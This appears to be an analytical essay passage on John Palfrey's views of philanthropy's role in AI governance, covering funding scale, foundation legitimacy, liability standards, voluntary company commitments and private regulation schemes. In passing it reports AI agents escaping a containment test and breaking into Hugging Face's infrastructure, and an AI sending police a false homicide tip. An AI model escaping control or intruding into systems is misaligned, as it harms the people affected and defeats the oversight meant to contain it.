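AI Now, the Pulitzer Center and Data & Society each received money from both MacArthur and the pool. The pool also funded DAIR and TechEquity, which Palfrey had praised in his essay. Repeated support lets an organisation keep its staff, which matters in a fragile field, but it also leaves much of the field dependent on the judgment of a few funders.

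### Is it enough money?

Palfrey's argument requires a public-interest counterweight, meaning an institution with enough expertise, money and independence to contest industry's influence over AI. Humanity AI has committed an average of $100 million a year. After the November elections, Schneier and Sanders (2026) wrote in *The Guardian* that AI companies and their boosters had spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" on those elections. Over a two-year federal election cycle, Humanity AI would spend about $200 million, so at first sight the sums are not very different.

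That comparison makes the foundations look stronger than they are, though. The industry figure covers only election spending, and the industry also spends money on lobbying, while Humanity AI's money is spread across causes from artists' rights to school policy. American tax law also bars charities from backing candidates and private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying, so a foundation can pay for a study of an AI bill but not for advertisements against the senators who blocked it.

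Palfrey conceded in the essay that philanthropy has much less money than the technology sector. A counterweight doesn't need equal money if its work is credible, since one well-documented investigation can cost a company far more than the grant that funded it. But the work must reach some people who have power over the company.

Philanthropy is also not united behind Palfrey's aims. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*, reported that the Gates Foundation would spend $1 billion over two years, five times Humanity AI's annual rate. The foundation focuses more on spreading the benefits of AI than on safeguards, for instance by training models on local languages and advising small farmers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes another group, including Gates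 and the Ballmer Group, that plans to spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for people such as public defenders and social workers. Palfrey regards this variety among donors as one of philanthropy's strengths, but it is a weakness for anyone hoping that foundations will restrain the industry, because a lot of their money will go towards getting more people to use AI.

AI companies are also becoming a source of charitable money. Anthropic has said it will commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which could be worth around $70 billion, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). That would be 140 times Humanity AI's five-year commitment and nearly three times the combined endowments of MacArthur and Ford. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expected the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations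 in the world. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and that nonprofits are already preparing to expand.

Some of this money has arrived. The OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits in *Supporting Communities* (2026), after a first fund of the same size in 2025. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI tools or none. But one of the fund's three priorities is local journalism and media, and a newsroom that depends on the foundation's money may hesitate to investigate OpenAI, even if nobody asks it to hold back.

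Humanity AI can't match these sums, but Palfrey's case for independent funding was stronger in late 2026 than when he made it. If charities come to rely on fortunes made in AI, money from elsewhere becomes more valuable because it is relatively scarce.

### Independence and legitimacy

Humanity AI's funders have financial ties to the technology industry. Omidyar Network's wealth comes from eBay, Packard's from Hewlett-Packard and Kapor's from the software company Lotus. Any large endowment invested in the stock market probably also gains when AI companies do. None of this shows that a member has treated AI companies leniently, and MacArthur gave one of its largest grants to AI Now, a persistent critic of the industry.

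The pool's $500,000 grant to the Partnership on AI is a harder case. Technology companies including Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded the organisation in 2016, and Partnership on AI (2026) describes itself as a community of organisations from industry, civil society, academia and philanthropy. It produces voluntary guidance on responsible business practices. This guidance closely resembles the code Palfrey recommended in 2007, but it lacks the enforcement he wanted then.

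The grant can reasonably be defended because philanthropic money makes the organisation less dependent on its company members, and people who talk to companies regularly learn things that outsiders don't. It also fits the essay, in which Palfrey wanted civil society, developers and philanthropies to work together. But an organisation whose job is to bring companies and their critics to agreement is badly placed to contest what the companies want. Humanity AI is funding both cooperation and opposition, and each can hinder the other.

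Palfrey admits that philanthropy, like technology, concentrates wealth in a few hands and is "relatively unregulated", and that some of its practices have done more harm than good. He cites critics including the political theorist Rob Reich, who argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that a large foundation turns private wealth into public influence, with help from a tax break, without answering to voters or customers. Someone who objects to a few executives deciding the future of AI could fairly object to a few unelected foundation presidents deciding who speaks for the public.

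Humanity AI's members tend not to mention that the public did not choose the grantees. In *Who Controls AI?*, the Siegel Family Endowment asks who gets to shape the changes AI brings and answers, "the public does". The Ford Foundation cited a Pew survey in which 55% of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. That is a good reason to give people more control, but it doesn't show that they want foundations to exercise it for them.

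Palfrey defends foundations on the grounds that they have no profit motive, represent many points of view and can supply "patient capital" for work that takes decades. Otherwise, he says, the tax break would make no sense, and it would be more efficient to tax the money and spend it on current needs. Reich ends up defending foundations on similar grounds, as a way to pay for long experiments that markets and elected governments avoid. The lack of a profit motive removes one conflict of interest, but it doesn't make a foundation accountable to anyone.

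A better defence is that the grantees can only persuade. An AI company can release a model to millions of people without asking them, but anyone can ignore a report about it from Data & Society. It is much less worrying for unelected people to advise than to rule. But this defence works only because somebody else makes the decisions, and it gets weaker as the grants succeed.

In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, shares Palfrey's doubts about both companies and governments but proposes a stronger remedy. The board is less financially independent than a Humanity AI grantee, because Meta is the only contributor to the trust that pays for it, but it has more power over the company, because its rulings on individual cases are binding.

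Under the proposal, oversight bodies would choose their own members, make binding decisions, and get their money from a source that no single company controls. One option is an industry-wide fund like those that paid to expand internet access. Such a fund could grow with the industry, unlike foundation grants. But AI companies would have little reason to keep paying into it, or to obey the bodies it financed, unless a law required them to.

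## 2026: enforceable limits and legal liability

In the spring of 2026, Palfrey wrote about AI mainly in terms of human agency and barely mentioned law. In his annual essay for the MacArthur Foundation, *Overcoming Disruption by Reacting, Reexamining, and Reimagining the Future*, Palfrey (2026) wrote that people are AI's "designers, users, creators, and architects" and need not accept whichever system makes the most money. A week later, *Time* published his op-ed on AI agents, programs that act for a user in places like email and bank accounts. Currier (2026) reproduced part of it in *Agency in the Age of AI*, including Palfrey's objection to giving technology "agency that humans should hold". In May, when Humanity AI announced its first pooled grants, Omidyar Network quoted him as wanting communities to have "a seat at the table".

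By the end of November he was asking for criminal liability.

### The September post

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the leaders of two other large AI companies seemed to agree that development should slow down. In July OpenAI's models had escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broken into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026), within a few weeks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. In *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, Hendrix (2026) listed headlines from that week in September about Iran using Anthropic's model to target American warships and a possible attempt to make biological weapons with it.

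Palfrey responded on his blog the next day, calling the agreement "a good thing — not enough, but a good thing". He said it was unclear whether anything would change, and described the agreement as words from companies "with a long track record of mostly just charging ahead".

Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, read the warnings less generously, as misdirection, because the executives talked as if they were passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. By November, Palfrey had moved some way towards this view. He suspected that each new executive who warned about AI was partly advertising how advanced the company's technology was.

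In the September post he called three ideas sound. The first was "genuine third-party verification of alignment mechanisms", meaning that a body outside an AI company's control would check the company's methods for making models behave as intended. He didn't say who would do the checking, or what would happen to a company that failed. The second was "some guardrails on technical development", meaning limits on how companies build AI. He didn't say whether a law would impose them.

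The third was international cooperation, perhaps through treaties, so that no country could race ahead and gain a permanent advantage. Palfrey made this case at more length in an essay for the anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, arguing that US legal norms are not enough to guide AI worldwide. As evidence that countries can cooperate, he cited the UN's climate science panel and the AI principles that the G20 adopted in 2019. But the climate panel has no power over anyone's emissions and the G20 principles aren't binding, so they are poor precedents for a treaty that stops a government from training a dangerous model.

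Palfrey also wrote that "pure" industry self-regulation was not the only alternative to doing nothing. That leaves room for companies to write some of the rules and a public authority to enforce them.

### The November post

On 30 November Palfrey wrote that societies had for too long let technology companies "simply promise to self-regulate". "They don't, and they won't," he added, because "they have a different set of incentives". He claimed that decades of data prove self-regulation is not enough to protect people, but did not cite any.

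Palfrey wanted "publicly-supported limits on what companies can do", with commitments from more than one country. By "publicly-supported" he probably meant at least that voters favour the limits, since his next sentence is about voters' worries over AI in the November elections. He may also have meant that the state backs them. He also wanted enough liability, "both civil and criminal", that people with "reason to know" they are releasing a harmful technology would hesitate.

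Liability fits Palfrey's diagnosis better than most of his earlier proposals. If companies behave badly because harm to other people costs them nothing, making them pay for it changes their incentives directly, unlike the ethics training he recommended in 2025. Liability also covers accidents during development, like the Hugging Face attack, because a victim can sue whether or not the model was on sale.

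Palfrey rejected the argument that someone else will build dangerous AI anyway. "It is still the case that humans are coding computers to do something," he wrote. This is a fair answer to people who call the outcome inevitable, but it doesn't help a company or country that would lose by stopping alone. Solving that problem would take the international commitments, which he mentions in one sentence.

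### What "reason to know" means

In American civil law, a person has reason to know a fact when they hold information from which a reasonable person would infer it. "Should know" differs because it implies a duty to find out.

Suppose a company releases a model and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's network. Under strict liability, the hospital would have to show that the model caused the harm, and the company's knowledge and care would not matter. Under negligence, the hospital would have to show that the company took less care than a reasonable developer, for instance by skipping a test that competitors run. Under a reason-to-know standard, it would have to show that the company had information pointing to the danger, such as an internal test in which the model broke into a similar network. Recklessness usually requires that the company knew of a serious and unjustified risk and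 released the model anyway, although American civil courts have often accepted reason to know in place of actual knowledge.

Taken literally, Palfrey's standard would require victims to prove more than negligence does, and they can already sue for negligence. It would also discourage testing, because a company that never checks whether its model can attack hospitals has less reason to know that it can. Combining liability with the duty to test that he proposed in 2023 is the obvious fix, since companies could not then avoid the information, but he doesn't connect the two. He was writing a short blog post and may have meant the phrase loosely.

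The phrase makes more sense for criminal liability, where punishing a person for an honest mistake seems much harsher than making a company pay for one. One precedent is the federal law that makes it a crime to sell a device when the seller knows, or has reason to know, that its design makes it primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications. But that law concerns devices with one main purpose, while Palfrey's wording covers any technology that "could be harmful to humans", which would include cars and kitchen knives. A workable statute would have to specify how likely and how serious the harm must be.

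A company would find it awkward to tell a jury that it had no reason to know of a danger its chief executive had publicly described in a 3,800-word essay. But general warnings of catastrophe probably wouldn't prove that the company knew of the particular flaw that hurt the victim, and lawyers would soon advise executives to stop writing such essays.

### When liability deters

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Palfrey's. A firm gains 10 by releasing a model early, but doing so carries a 1% chance of causing harm worth 2,000. The expected harm is 1% of 2,000, or 20, twice the gain.

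| Situation | Firm's expected cost | Does it release early? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm always pays for the full harm | 1% × 2,000 = 20 | No |
| A court holds it liable 30% of the time | 1% × 30% × 2,000 = 6 | Yes |
| It is always liable but has assets of only 500 | 1% × 500 = 5 | Yes |
| Both problems at once | 1% × 30% × 500 = 1.5 | Yes |

In the second case, early release would remain profitable unless the chance of being held liable exceeded 50%. Courts could instead slightly more than triple the damages to make up for the cases that victims lose. Higher damages would make no difference in the third case, because the firm cannot pay even the original sum.

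A company can pay damages only up to the value of its assets. A start-up with a capable model may own very little, and no company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic, even one worth $2 trillion, the hypothetical valuation VandeHei and Allen (2026) used for Anthropic in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*. This is the best argument for the criminal half of Palfrey's proposal, since an executive can be imprisoned even when the company has no assets left. It is also an argument for limits that apply before release, which work whether or not the company can pay afterwards.

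The example assumes that the firm knows the true risk. A firm that sincerely puts the chance of harm at 0.1% expects to pay only 2, so it releases the model even under full liability. AI companies may well be prone to underestimating the risk, because people who think a model is too dangerous are less likely to stay and build it.

Liability can also deter releases that would benefit society overall. If releasing a model early would gain the firm 10, bring other people benefits worth 30 and cause harm worth 20, the net benefit to society would be 20. But a firm liable for all the harm would lose 10, so it would hold the model back. Palfrey acknowledges "untold benefits" from new technology but doesn't say how the law should allow for them.

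### Have the companies kept their promises?

The most systematic evidence concerns the promises companies made to the Biden White House from 2023 on. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average was 17% for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model, and 11 companies scored zero in that category.

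These scores support Palfrey, but a company that protected its weights well and published nothing about it would score zero, and there are good reasons not to publish security details. The scores show that outsiders often couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises, which is a weaker finding than that companies broke them. This is still a serious problem for anyone who wants the public to rely on promises.

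Competition can also lead a company to drop a voluntary commitment. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that Anthropic abandoned its safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given what its competitors were doing. Anthropic had one of the strongest policies in the industry, so its reversal comes close to directly confirming Palfrey's point about incentives.

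The money at stake helps explain such decisions. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who pointed out that a company recoups much of the cost of a leading model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. Every week of delay shortens that period. Ball was complaining about government restrictions on releases, but a company that delays voluntarily loses the same money, and its rivals may gain it.

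Incentives explain only part of what went wrong in the summer of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, also had a serious containment failure. Part of the problem is that nobody yet knows how to contain these systems reliably. Changing who is liable would not supply that knowledge, though it might lead to more funding for research.

The White House commitment of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, and "morally binding", the phrase in the title of Wheeler's critical article, fairly describes its force. VandeHei and Allen describe a basic framework in which companies regulate themselves, and potentially each other, without formal government monitoring. Palfrey did not mention the commitment in his November post, so his general contempt for promises is not a verdict on it.

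Within weeks, the administration itself seemed to want something firmer. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House announced that it was "not optional" for companies to report security incidents and remedy the harm, VandeHei and Allen report. It is unclear what would make this compulsory without a statute. European law goes further on paper. OpenAI reported its July incident to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The title continues "If We're Lucky", so the duty may be less certain than it sounds.

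### What the companies disclosed

AI companies also published damaging information about themselves in 2026, so "They don't" is too sweeping. LawAI notes that OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in. In September, according to Barrett, Anthropic published a report on criminals and state-sponsored groups that had used its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. Outsiders would probably not have found out about that misuse otherwise, because misuse of that kind happens in customers' private conversations.

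But disclosure probably costs a company much less than holding back a product, and it often comes after the damage. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face's systems when the company reported it.

A defender of Palfrey could say that a company can stop behaving responsibly whenever it likes. Anthropic dropped its safety guarantee, and nobody outside the company could make it keep the promise. Anthropic itself seems to see the problem. Before Amodei's September essay, it had already called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported, and it would have had less need to do so if it trusted self-restraint. A defender could also say that the companies were protecting their reputations or trying to head off legislation. That may be true, but it is a weaker defence because it concedes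 that they behave responsibly under some conditions.

A narrower version of Palfrey's claim is convincing. Companies do some of what they promise, but the public cannot count on it, especially when a competitor is about to overtake them.

### Private and hybrid governance

Some critics of government regulation agree that promises aren't enough. In his 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI*, Ball proposes that government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from civil suits over their customers' misuse of the models.

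The argument for this is that private bodies can hire experts at market salaries and rewrite their standards in weeks, while statutes quickly go out of date. The proposal addresses Palfrey's complaint that governments lack technical skill, and partly addresses his point about incentives, because protection from lawsuits is worth money to a company. It would also provide outside checking. But it would remove some of the liability that Palfrey wants to increase, and a company confident of winning in court could choose not to take part.

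The two proposals are more compatible than they look. The Dispatch points out that private governance works only if liability is unpleasant enough that companies will join to escape it. Palfrey's tougher liability would therefore make Ball's certificates more valuable. A worse problem, according to the same article, is that governments that hand oversight to private bodies have less reason to understand the technology themselves. They would then be poor judges of whether a certifier was doing its job.

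Google's proposal relies less on the courts. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, suggests an independent body, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, that would set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify independent audits. For widely used applications, Walker would adapt existing laws. A common standard has an advantage over separate promises because a company that spends heavily on safety loses less if its rivals must meet the same standard. Federal oversight would also give the public some say. But the audits would be voluntary, so rivals would not have to meet the standard, and Palfrey's main objection would stand. Google would presumably also help pay for the body that judged its models.

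Two other schemes would be compulsory. Thomas would let the industry write binding safety rules under government supervision, as in financial regulation. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would have governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. The government would set the goals, and the regulators would compete to find technical ways of meeting them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so at least one person with a large stake in the industry has argued for compulsory oversight of it.

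Either scheme could satisfy most of what Palfrey asked for in 2026, and both resemble the code with legal force that he favoured in the 2000s. They meet his objection about incentives because a company could not leave the scheme when the rules became expensive to follow. They do less to meet his wish that ordinary people decide what AI is for, since experts and companies would still write the detailed rules.

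Hadfield and Clark's version also has a weakness, because an AI company choosing among licensed regulators would have reason to prefer a lenient one. Banks had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to securities that later collapsed. The government would have to notice that a regulator was too lenient and withdraw its licence, which takes the technical expertise that Palfrey says governments too often lack.
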